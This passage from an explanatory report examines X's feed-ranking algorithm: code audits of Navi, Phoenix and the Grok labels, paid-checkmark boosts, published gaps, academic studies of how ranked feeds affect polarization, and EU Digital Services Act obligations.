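Twitter gave blue checkmarks to accounts it had verified as authentic and notable, but X sells them with its Premium subscription. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of a paying author's posts by 4 for readers who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. If Anna followed Ben and he paid, his post with a score of 0.02 would have ranked equally with a post scored 0.08 from a nonpaying author she also followed. Subscribers' posts could also reach readers who didn't follow them without the usual "social proof", such as a like from someone the reader followed.

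These boosts were gone from the running code by 2025, but Bekavac and Mayer found that the checkmark was still an input to Navi. The checkmark's effect is unknown. Navi could have learned that people are more likely to engage with accounts that have checkmarks, or that they are more likely to hide those accounts. Scoring the same posts with the checkmark on and then off would test this directly, but outsiders would need the model to do it.

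The audit found other possible advantages. Push notifications still used an older service that puts paying authors first by default. Verified accounts also got the highest possible starting weight in the calculation of reputation scores. In August 2026, a high reputation score exempted accounts from a check for coordinated spam. If X still calculates the score this way and counts paid checkmarks as verification, a subscription could help an account avoid that check.

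The new ranking system no longer seems to boost subscribers directly. Phoenix's published inputs don't include checkmarks, and none of the five score adjustments that JOPR found in the August code favors subscribers. The old boosts could still have an effect, because authors who gained an audience through them may get more reactions today, and Phoenix learns from reactions. With no checkmark input to switch on and off, researchers would have to compare similar authors who do and don't pay, or the same authors before and after they subscribe.

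### The 13 dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the code that builds the feed. The first two columns below summarize their list. The third column, which is not from their audit, compares the list with the August 2026 release, using X's notes and published readings of the code. "Not mentioned" means that the item doesn't appear in those sources, but X may still have published it.

| Missing from the 2025 code | What it would show | After August 2026 |
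|---|---|---|
| The Navi ranking model | How X scores posts | No longer relevant if Phoenix has replaced Navi, as X's notes suggest |
| The Phoenix ranking model, then switched off by default | Whether and how Phoenix ranks posts | Partly filled: X published the code for training and running it, but not the trained production weights |
| The services that supply SimClusters scores | How shared interests affect ranking | Unclear: the release includes SimClusters, but the accounts don't cover the live scores |
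| Settings and data behind the reputation score | How reputation affects ranking | Not mentioned |
| The prompts and model behind Grok's labels | How Grok produces them | Partly filled: the code names some models, but X withheld most prompts |
| Definitions of Grok's labels, including political inclination | What each label means | Mostly missing, since the prompts probably contain the definitions |
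| ID numbers of Grok's topics | Which topic each score refers to | Not mentioned |
| The source of the evergreen table | What makes a post "evergreen" | Not mentioned |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | Which videos the feed can retrieve regardless of age | Not mentioned |
| The source of gold, grey and older checkmarks | How X assigns them | Not mentioned |
| The product behind the For You video carousel | How X selects and ranks its videos | Not mentioned |
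| The values of the 30 ranking weights | Which reactions X rewards | Filled for the new system |
| Switches for Grok's labels, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | Which features are running | Partly filled: X published many settings, but at least one ranking switch was missing in December |

By this comparison, X has clearly filled the gap in ranking weights, which matters most for the claim that Grok replaced engagement metrics. It has partly filled three other gaps and made one irrelevant.

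With the trained production weights, the numbers inside the model, researchers could see how Phoenix arrives at a 5% chance that Anna will like a post. To check the labels, they would need the prompts and a sample of the stored labels.

The evergreen table is a less obvious gap. Bekavac and Mayer found that posts on this list could reach the feed through extra sources, including one that crossed national borders, all of them off by default. If X has turned them on, a person or system is choosing posts for extra distribution by rules that outsiders can't see. The name is misleading, since evergreen posts still had to be less than 48 hours old to enter the main ranking.

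Bekavac and Mayer accept that X has trade secrets and that publishing every moderation rule would help people evade it. But they point out that outsiders can't judge whether these reasons justify a particular omission. Narayanan went further in *Twitter showed us its algorithm* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), arguing that the risk of gaming is not in principle an argument against transparency, because platforms can detect gaming and make their algorithms more resistant to it.

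X could adopt several of the auditors' proposals without publishing its models. For example, it could release its live settings, mark the code that no longer runs, report the accuracy of each Grok label, and update the public version whenever the feed changes. The August weights and the weekly releases that followed partly meet the proposals on settings and updates.

### "Redacted" code

Researchers had complained about missing information since the first release. In April 2023, *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) reported that critics said the code lacked data vital to understanding it. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics added that Twitter had made it prohibitively expensive for outside researchers to get data through its API, which other software uses to request posts. This made it harder to study what the published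 code did.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly criticized the January 2026 release, calling it a "redacted" version of the algorithm in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He said such releases give "a pretense that they're being transparent" and the impression that outsiders could use them for oversight, which he said was "not really possible at all". In one respect, X was less open than in 2023, because it now withheld the ranking weights, citing security.

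Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social networks, told Engadget that X had published code to run the algorithm, but "we don't have the model that you need ...". Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data. He said that if the data were biased, the model could be biased too, however carefully X designed the rest of the system.

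These criticisms were fair, but some of the researchers' comparisons with the 2023 system were not. Lazzaroni said the old system scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares, while the new one relied on Grok's predictions of what a user would do. But the 2023 formula also used predicted reactions. Thickstun said more decisions were moving into neural networks that even X's engineers might not understand. That is true of decisions that used to depend on hand-designed features, but the 2023 ranker was already a neural network, so the change was smaller than Thickstun's comment suggests.

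Thickstun was also right about the advice that spread on X after the January release. One post with more than 350,000 views told users that X would reward people who "conversate", and another warned them not to switch topics. Nobody could have learned either of these things from the code without the weights or the model.

### X's answer in August

After the May update, X's next major response was the much larger release of August 13, which added the filters that remove problematic posts. X had also let some researchers see the code before publication, but Pensler noted in *Auf GitHub* that it did not name them. Without names or a published report, outsiders can't tell what these researchers saw or what they thought of it.

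Keith Coleman, the X vice president who presented the release, wanted people to audit and criticize the code. Social Media Today reported that he suggested users give the code and their own account data to any large language model and ask what affects their posts. This could help people find the relevant rules among thousands of lines. But a language model can't determine why a particular post did badly without the trained ranker and the readers' histories.

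The release met some of the January criticisms. It restored the ranking weights and gave Lazzaroni and others much more of the code they would need for a simulation. They would still have to train their own model, and Foroughifar's request for the real training data remains largely unmet. (Publishing records of users' behavior would be a serious breach of privacy, so researchers would need some form of controlled access.)

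Antipov judged that the feed was no longer an almost complete black box. That seems right for the scoring rules. An outsider can now calculate the score from a given set of predictions, but still can't check whether the predictions are accurate or fair.

### Under the Hood

X also introduced Under the Hood, a tool that addresses a long-standing complaint about "shadowbanning", the word people use when they suspect that a platform is hiding their posts without telling them. In its announcement, X avoided the term and said that people would be able to see the labels on their accounts and posts. According to Roboin Blog (2026), X avoided it because it defines the word differently from many users, who would apply it to practices that X acknowledges.

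The August code shows how someone could get that impression. JOPR found that X has two sets of visibility rules, depending on whether the reader follows the author. Posts from followed accounts skip 26 of the checks that apply to strangers' posts. Some of the skipped checks use "high-recall" spam classifiers, which catch more spam but also flag more legitimate posts. If a classifier wrongly flags Ben's post, his followers may still see it, but it disappears from strangers' feeds. Ben would keep getting likes from friends and might never learn why nobody else responded.

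Under the Hood lets users download a file covering the labels applied to their account and posts in the previous month. X first offered it to randomly chosen accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times in the past month. Roboin Blog's author did not have access at launch but did by August 31.

Reports differed on how much the tool would reveal. Social Media Today expected it to help users check individual posts, but the tool's own page offers "aggregate stats", and Global Dating Insights' *X opens more of its ranking algorithm code to the public* also described the data as aggregate. If the file contains only totals, Ben might learn that X labeled three of his posts as spam but not which three, so he would have trouble changing his behavior or contesting a mistake. The file is also in JSON, a format meant mainly for software. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent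 plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) called the tool useful in theory but much less clear in practice.

The tool can confirm some restrictions, but a file that lists none wouldn't prove that X hadn't reduced an account's reach. Phoenix can rank a post low because it predicts that few people will react to it, and no label records this. Replies from exempt accounts can also score zero without a label.

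X has since expanded Under the Hood to cover legal restrictions, as Washenko (2026) reported on September 21 in *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*. This helps authors distinguish restrictions X chose from those a country's law required, such as the election rule for Brazil.

### Does X run the code it publishes?

Even a complete release would not prove that X uses the same code to build Anna's feed, because outsiders can't see which files X has loaded onto its servers. X could publish one version and run another, by design, by mistake or because the public copy was out of date. In March 2023, Musk said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer counted only two substantive updates to the public repository from 2023 in the years since.

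The same code can also behave differently under different settings. X can change settings while the system is running and give different values to different groups of users in an experiment. The 2025 code even had an option to vary the ranking weights randomly for each user and day, though it was off by default. In the August code, JOPR found a setting that could withhold a fixed percentage of post-and-reader pairs for experiments. Its default was zero. At 5%, Anna would never be shown about one in twenty of the posts she might otherwise have seen, and their authors would have no way of knowing.

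Phoenix adds another difficulty because X trains it continuously. Two identical copies of the code could rank the same posts differently if they used versions of the model from different days. SpaceXAI invited Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, to help with the release. Tang wrote about this problem in August in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), warning that publishing the running weights alone could create fraud-related risks and still wouldn't identify which system X had released.

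Tang proposed a solution for AI models in general that could also work for the feed. A company would publish a hash of each version it deploys. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. An auditor with a copy of Phoenix could then check that its hash matched the one X had published. The hash would also have to cover X's settings and prompts, since they affect the feed too.

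A matching hash identifies a file but doesn't prove that X used it. Tang's second step is therefore to run tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can produce a signed record, called an attestation, of the software it ran. In the third step, the company deposits a copy of the system and commits to a schedule for revealing it, so that others can check the hash and the test results later. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show that a particular model produced a particular result without revealing the model's weights.

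This would be demanding for a feed that changes constantly. X would need to keep a record of each version, and auditors would need to test real requests, not just a demonstration prepared for them. A simpler inspection could still be useful if auditors chose some feeds at random and X let them recreate the rankings from saved data, settings and model versions.

The outside review that Musk promised in July could take this form. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) described X as already "implementing a rigorous mechanism", but Musk had only said what X would do after its security review. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) found a mixed record on his earlier promises. In 2024, xAI released Grok-1 six days after he announced the release. In August 2025, he said Grok 3 would be public in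 about six months, but it had not appeared by July 2026.

To verify the release, reviewers would have to examine the live system and compare it with the public code. No one seems to have publicly reported completing such a check by early December 2026. Tang's work on the release and the early access for unnamed researchers don't amount to one.

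## What studies of users and feeds have found

Researchers can study X's feed without its code by recording what it shows people, or by changing what people see and measuring the effect. The results describe the feed X ran, but only at the time of the study. The main studies end in November 2024, ten months before the earliest public code in which Bekavac and Mayer found Phoenix, and no one seems to have published an audit of feeds from 2026. These studies therefore show what earlier models did when they ranked posts by predicted engagement, which is still the basis of X's score, but they don't test the Grok-based ranker.

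### The "ragebait" study of August 2026

In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that saved posts from their For You and Following feeds. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published the results on August 17, 2026, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited participants using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on people's judgments then labeled the values each post expressed.

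The researchers looked only at posts from accounts each person followed and calculated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared these values with the person's own using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if they are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

People had chosen accounts whose posts fit their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The algorithm then favored posts that fit them worse:

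| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm favored | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the figure for favored posts was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore seems reliable, but the feed may have been close to neutral for Republicans.

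The word "ragebait" comes from press coverage such as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Epstein and colleagues did not measure whether posts were meant to provoke. The algorithm most favored the values of following rules, security and tradition, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability. A post about security could be an angry complaint about crime or a reminder to lock the door.

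The link to anger depends on the replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but their replies didn't follow the same pattern. Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. The researchers suggest that when a Democrat argues with a post, the system treats the reply as strong evidence of interest and shows them more posts like it.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The team had labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. Only 6.8% of engagement events were replies, which would be about 65 replies if that share applies to these events. The researchers call for an experiment to test the explanation. Stanford HAI overstated the result when it reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because the likes and reposts showed the opposite. The study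 also leaves out posts from strangers, which made up about half of a typical feed.

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, and Engadget had no formal response either. Bier replied on X, but 404 Media calls him the former head of product, so he may not have been speaking for the company. He wrote, "This is no longer true," and pointed to the extra weight X gave in July to replies between people who follow each other.

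Bier did not dispute the finding for 2024, and he admitted that angry replies had been spreading ragebait, which supports part of the proposed explanation. But he gave no data for his claim that the July change had fixed the problem, and the weights X published five days before his post only partly support that claim. Ordinary replies counted for less relative to likes than in 2023, but a reply to a mutual follow's original post counted 40 times as much as a like, up from 27. If Anna keeps arguing about politics with an old school friend who follows her back, the change would tend to show her more of that friend's posts.

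### Switching the ranked feed on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* between July and September 2023, soon after X published its first ranking code. They randomly assigned American users to the For You feed or the Following feed, which was then chronological, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

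About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Among these roughly 1,200 people, switching to For You changed several political opinions:

- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
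- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The margins of error are wide. For the question about Trump, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, since Democrats' views hardly changed. The switch did not measurably change users' party affiliation or their feelings toward the other party.

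Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed had already changed whom people followed. Among people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off doesn't unfollow those accounts. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

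This result matters for any later test of Grok. If X moved existing users to a new ranker and their opinions stayed the same, the old ranker might already have influenced those opinions.

The researchers also used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed:

| | Chronological feed | For You feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
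| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The ranked feed increased the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones, although these participants still saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The larger change was a shift from posts by news organizations to posts by activists and entertainment accounts.

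The last row is relevant to the claim about engagement metrics, because posts in the 2023 feed had almost five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological feed. The ranker may not have sorted posts by like count, since a model that predicts what each user will like would also tend to favor posts that many people have liked. Repeating this measurement would show whether the feed now gives less popular posts a better chance of being seen, as X has promised small accounts since 2025.

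### What people say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 Twitter users about posts from their own feeds between February 11 and 27, 2023. The researchers collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown each person and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. The researchers did not change anyone's feed, so they measured reactions to individual posts, not the effects of using the ranked feed for weeks.

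The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24) than the newest posts. Among political posts, the difference in anger was 0.75. Reading the ranked posts also made people feel slightly worse about the other side (−0.17).

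For each post, the survey asked people whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked feed's choices (0.06), but for political posts they preferred the newest ones (−0.18). Predicted engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted overall, and for politics it favored the posts they wanted less.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten posts each person had said they wanted most. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's version, but the reduction came almost entirely from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's version. People had only about twenty posts to choose from, half of which the engagement ranker had picked, so they may have seen few civil posts from opponents. The participants were younger and more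 often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

X's formula already penalizes posts that users are expected to mark "not interested". But Milli and colleagues point out that such explicit feedback is harder to predict than likes because platforms have so few examples to learn from.

### What a language model did to the feed

A team led by Stanford researchers used a language model to control part of X's ranking, without X's cooperation, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited Democrats and Republicans between July 7 and August 14, 2024, and 1,256 of them completed the ten-day experiment.

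Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. The software identified political posts, and a language model then checked each one for eight things, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the intervention, about one in ten posts that participants saw met this standard.

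The extension did not change the feed for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group, which reduced exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a separate experiment, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. The control group in each experiment saw its feed in the original order. About three-quarters of all participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience.

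People rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). By the end, the group that saw fewer hostile posts was 2.1 degrees warmer than its control group, and the group that saw more was 2.5 degrees colder. The effect was similar for both parties. The researchers compare its size to about three years of the long-term rise in US partisan hostility. Two degrees is a small change, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment, so the effect could have faded within weeks. Seeing fewer hostile posts also lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 in surveys placed inside the feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

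The reordering may have reduced engagement. In the first version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X or in the rates of likes and reposts. They later published the study in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see. The Decoder also reported less time and fewer likes. The two versions may have measured engagement differently. If the later result is right, X would lose a little engagement by making feeds calmer, at least in the short term.

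Of these studies, this one comes closest to what many people probably imagined when they read the March 2026 headlines. A language model read the posts, and its judgments changed their order regardless of how likely anyone was to react. The researchers chose the model's goal, and with different instructions it could have promoted hostile posts, as it did in the second experiment. The study also relied on X's engagement-based ranker to select most of the posts initially.

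The extension added about three seconds the first time someone opened the feed, a delay that X could avoid by using stored Grok labels.

Other researchers have given language models different goals. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users assign weights to a set of human values, and a language model labels posts so that software can reorder the feed to match. Musk promised similar control over the feed in October 2025. One entry in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate posts by quality and by how well they challenged political stereotypes, then replaced the most political fifth of a user's feed with the highest-rated posts.

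A feed based on people's values could also isolate them. Epstein told 404 Media that he found the prospect of "value echo chambers" scary, and the simulated feed that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated wishes gives his concern some support.

### Test accounts during the 2024 election

Researchers can also create test accounts and record what X shows them. This lets researchers control whom an account follows and what it does, though a test account is only a rough substitute for a person.

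In October 2024, Fortune (2024) set up 12 accounts that neither followed Musk nor engaged with his posts. All 12 saw one of his posts within two sessions, and his posts appeared in about 90% of sessions. The sample is tiny, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts from October 2 to November 19, 2024, and collected 9.79 million posts. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced selection and 30 followed nobody. The researchers used the balanced accounts as their baseline because they wanted to study posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, and no chronological feed of those posts exists for comparison.

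Compared with that baseline, left- and right-leaning accounts both saw more posts from strangers on their own side and fewer from strangers on the other. A few popular authors received much of the exposure, especially in right-leaning accounts' feeds. The feeds of accounts that followed nobody leaned right, which suggests that new users got a right-leaning feed by default. Musk's own posts, which strongly favored Trump at the time, may account for part of this lean.

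Ye and colleagues had these accounts never like or reply to anything, to keep them comparable. This left the ranker with almost no action history, so the findings apply best to people who have just joined.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues had a language model operate accounts on X. From November 5 to 28, 2024, they ran 1,120 accounts based on 14 invented people, whose ages, home cities and political views came from census and survey data. GPT-4o read each post and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account browsed both feeds several times a day, and together the accounts viewed posts more than 200,000 times.

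The researchers measured amplification by comparing how often a kind of post appeared in the two feeds:

Amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

If 12% of the posts in an account's For You feed were toxic, compared with 10% in its Following feed, the amplification would be 20%. In the experiment, For You amplified toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts, but it did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall. Both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts in For You than in Following. Right-leaning accounts also saw fewer left-leaning posts in For You.

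Because 80 accounts shared each invented personality, Morosini and colleagues could also change an account's apparent age, gender or location while its behavior stayed the same. On average this made little difference, but it did affect some of the 14 personalities, in different directions.

The agents could not reply to posts, which helps test the explanation that Epstein and colleagues proposed. Left-leaning accounts still saw more right-leaning posts in For You, so a user's own angry replies cannot be the whole reason for this pattern. Other people's replies could still explain it, because the ranker learned from everyone.

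### Does the algorithm favor the right?

The idea that the feed favors right-wing content predates Musk's ownership. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept some randomly chosen users on the chronological version. Twitter researchers led by Ferenc Huszár used this experiment to study political amplification and published their results in 2022. Gauthier and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the algorithm already promoted right-wing content under the previous owners. Because Twitter assigned people to the feeds at random, the study's design was stronger than that of most later audits, which had to compare two feeds seen by the same person.

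The later studies agree that ranking changed the political mix, but they disagree on how much the left gained as well. Gauthier and colleagues found a small increase in liberal posts, while Morosini and colleagues found no significant one. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that 51 far-left participants saw about 22% more from far-left accounts they followed than they would have without the algorithm. The margin of error runs from 5% to 43%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

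These findings can be consistent with each other. A ranker that predicts reactions will show partisans more posts from their own side, because they tend to like them, and may also show everyone more posts that get strong reactions across the network. If right-leaning authors wrote more of the posts that drew strong reactions in 2023 and 2024, the feed would lean right even without a rule about politics.

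*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) uses data from before Twitter became X to compare the ranked and chronological feeds that the same people would have seen at the same moment. The algorithm increased Musk's exposure far more than anyone else's, whether the feed belonged to a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. Accounts lost visibility if they leaned left, posted a lot about politics or had one of Twitter's old verification badges. According to the paper, right-leaning accounts may have gained visibility because they posted more agitating content or got Musk's attention, rather than because of their politics.

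If posts by someone on the left reach fewer people, the reason may help predict whether that will continue under Grok. A bias that came from people's reactions should persist after a change of model, because Phoenix also learns from those reactions. X could have removed a preference built in by hand, like the 2023 multiplier for paying subscribers, along with other rules.

The studies also differ on whether the feed makes people more hostile toward the other party. Milli and colleagues found an effect immediately after people read a post, and Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week, but Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Piccardi's team removed nearly all the hostile posts and left most of the feed unchanged, whereas Gauthier's team switched users between X's own feeds. Switching changes everything at once, including the amount of entertainment, so opposing effects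 could cancel out.

### Testing the 2026 weights on 2024 posts

A simulation in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to testing part of the current system. Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking system, ran it on posts from the 2024 US election, and compared how far it spread posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility websites.

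Li and Gao are concerned that the weighted sum lets a post score well on likes and reposts alone, even if hardly anyone is expected to reply. They argue that likes and reposts take little thought compared with replies and quotes. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility posts, compared with 46% for high-credibility ones.

Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them made the gap in exposure worse. With the lower reply weight that X published in August 2026, the order of posts was almost the same as with the 2023 weights, and the gap did not change significantly. They propose a different kind of formula, which lowers a post's score unless the model expects enough replies and quotes. In the simulation, this cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by up to 8%.

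This proposal conflicts with the findings of Epstein and colleagues, who saw replies as a sign of confrontation. In the earlier example with Anna, the provocative stranger's post received 0.175 from expected replies and quotes, and the ordinary post from the account she follows received 0.050. A rule that demanded more replies would be more likely to penalize the ordinary post. Both teams could be right, since dubious news links and posts that start fights are different problems, but X cannot fix both just by changing how much a reply counts.

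The simulation also cannot show what Phoenix does, because Li and Gao did not have X's trained model and trained their own. Their main results held when they used a transformer, the same general design as Phoenix. They measured misinformation by the website a post linked to, so about 97% of the posts in their data had no rating.

### How to isolate Grok's effect

Repeating one of the 2024 studies now could show whether the results have changed, and the anonymized data that Epstein and colleagues published would make this easier. But a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the new ranker, because other things have also changed, including the ranking weights, Grok's spam labels and the July correction for mutual follows. That correction alone could affect the comparison, because the error may have filled feeds with strangers' posts, according to MediaPost's *X: Fixed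 Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026). People also write different things now than they did during the 2024 presidential campaign.

A chronological feed can help to separate changes in ranking from changes in what people write:

Change due to ranking = (For You after − chronological after) − (For You before − chronological before)

Gauthier and colleagues found that conservative posts made up 17.1% of For You and 14.6% of the chronological feed, a difference of 2.5 points. Suppose a new study found 22% and 18% (both invented figures). The conservative share of For You would have risen by 4.9 points, but the difference between the feeds would have grown by only 1.5, because followed accounts were posting more conservative content anyway.

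Grok now ranks the Following feed by default, so researchers who want a chronological feed would need its unfiltered version. The ranked feed also influences whom people follow, which gradually changes the chronological feed. Researchers could avoid this by saving each person's list of followed accounts at the start and building the chronological feed from that list throughout the study.

Even then, the result would be the combined effect of every change X had made to ranking. To find out what Grok contributed, X would have to run the old and new systems at the same time and assign users to them at random. To separate the effect of Phoenix from that of the Grok labels, the experiment would need four groups:

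| | Grok labels off | Grok labels on |
|---|---|---|
| **Old ranking model** | Group A | Group B |
| **Phoenix** | Group C | Group D |

All four groups would have the same candidate sources, filters and ranking weights. Comparing groups A and C would show the effect of Phoenix, and comparing A and B would show the effect of the labels. Group D would show whether the two interact, for example if labels matter more when the ranker cannot use them as inputs. Researchers would record participants' feeds for a few weeks before the change and for at least seven weeks after it. They would also survey participants on their opinions and on whether they wanted to see the posts they got.

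The experiment should include new users as well as existing ones, because existing users already follow accounts that the old ranker recommended. Comparing the groups would still not reveal whether authors write differently to rank higher under Phoenix, because their posts reach all four groups.

Only X could run this experiment, because outsiders don't have the old model or the trained weights for the new one. Twitter did something similar for years after 2016, so it would be technically feasible. X may already have some of the results, since companies usually test a new ranker on a fraction of users before giving it to everyone.

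## What regulators have examined

Regulators can demand internal documents and data that X does not have to make public. No regulator appears to have ruled yet on how X ranks posts. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has fined X for other failings and is still investigating the feed. French judges are investigating criminal allegations that include abuse of the algorithm.

### What EU law requires of a feed

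The Commission's cases rest on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe it as the first supranational law on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems. The DSA doesn't prescribe a ranking formula, and companies may still rank posts by predicted engagement. Its strictest rules apply only to very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), including X.

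Article 27, which applies to online platforms more generally, requires them to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the description must explain why users see what they see and include the most significant criteria. It must also cover the parameters' relative importance (Verfassungsblog, 2023). X could write that the For You feed favors posts a user is likely to react to, judging by that user's past behavior, and that an expected reply counts for more than an expected like.

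Releasing code alone does not meet this duty, because few users can read code and the explanation has to be in the terms and conditions. But Article 27 does not clearly require X to publish exact ranking weights. It probably doesn't cover the political-inclination label either, if X uses that label only for statistics.

Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms must also assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children or people's well-being. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider the recommender system. If the company finds a serious risk, it must take reasonable steps to reduce it, which can mean changing the ranking.

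For example, Bier admitted that X knew angry replies were spreading ragebait. If ragebait harms public debate, X should have recorded the problem in its risk assessment and explained how it would address it. Raising the reply weight for mutual follows could count as a step to reduce the risk, but X would need evidence that the change worked.

Article 38 requires each recommender system to have at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's interests and behavior, as Phoenix does with Anna's action history. *Recommender systems*, a compliance guide, lists chronological, random and popularity-only feeds as acceptable alternatives.

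The article restricts the use of personal data, not public engagement counts, so a feed that showed everyone the most-liked posts would comply. If Grok read every post and matched it to Anna's known interests, as Musk promised in 2025, the feed would be based on profiling even if it ignored likes.

X's chronological Following feed is probably a suitable option without profiling, although users have to select it because the Grok-based system now ranks Following by default. The chronological feed doesn't include recommended posts from accounts users don't follow. If For You counts as a separate recommender system, X may have to offer a version of it without profiling too.

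Article 40 requires very large platforms to let approved ("vetted") researchers study data relevant to systemic risks, including non-public data such as records of which posts X showed to whom. A separate rule gives qualifying researchers access to data that anyone can see on the platform. Researchers can count a post's likes from public data, but they would need internal data to find out why Anna saw it. Internal data could fill some of the gaps in the released code.

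### Two investigations involving Grok

On January 26, 2026, the European Commission announced an investigation of the Grok chatbot's features on X and extended another to cover Grok-based ranking. The press release, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), covers both investigations, which concern different software.

The chatbot investigation followed a scandal over sexualized images. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and users then asked the chatbot to undress real women and children in photos. X did not restrict the feature until January 8, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok AI*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, by law scholar Vergnolle (2026), cites an outside estimate that users generated and spread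 at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed such risks and sent the Commission the required report before launching the features.

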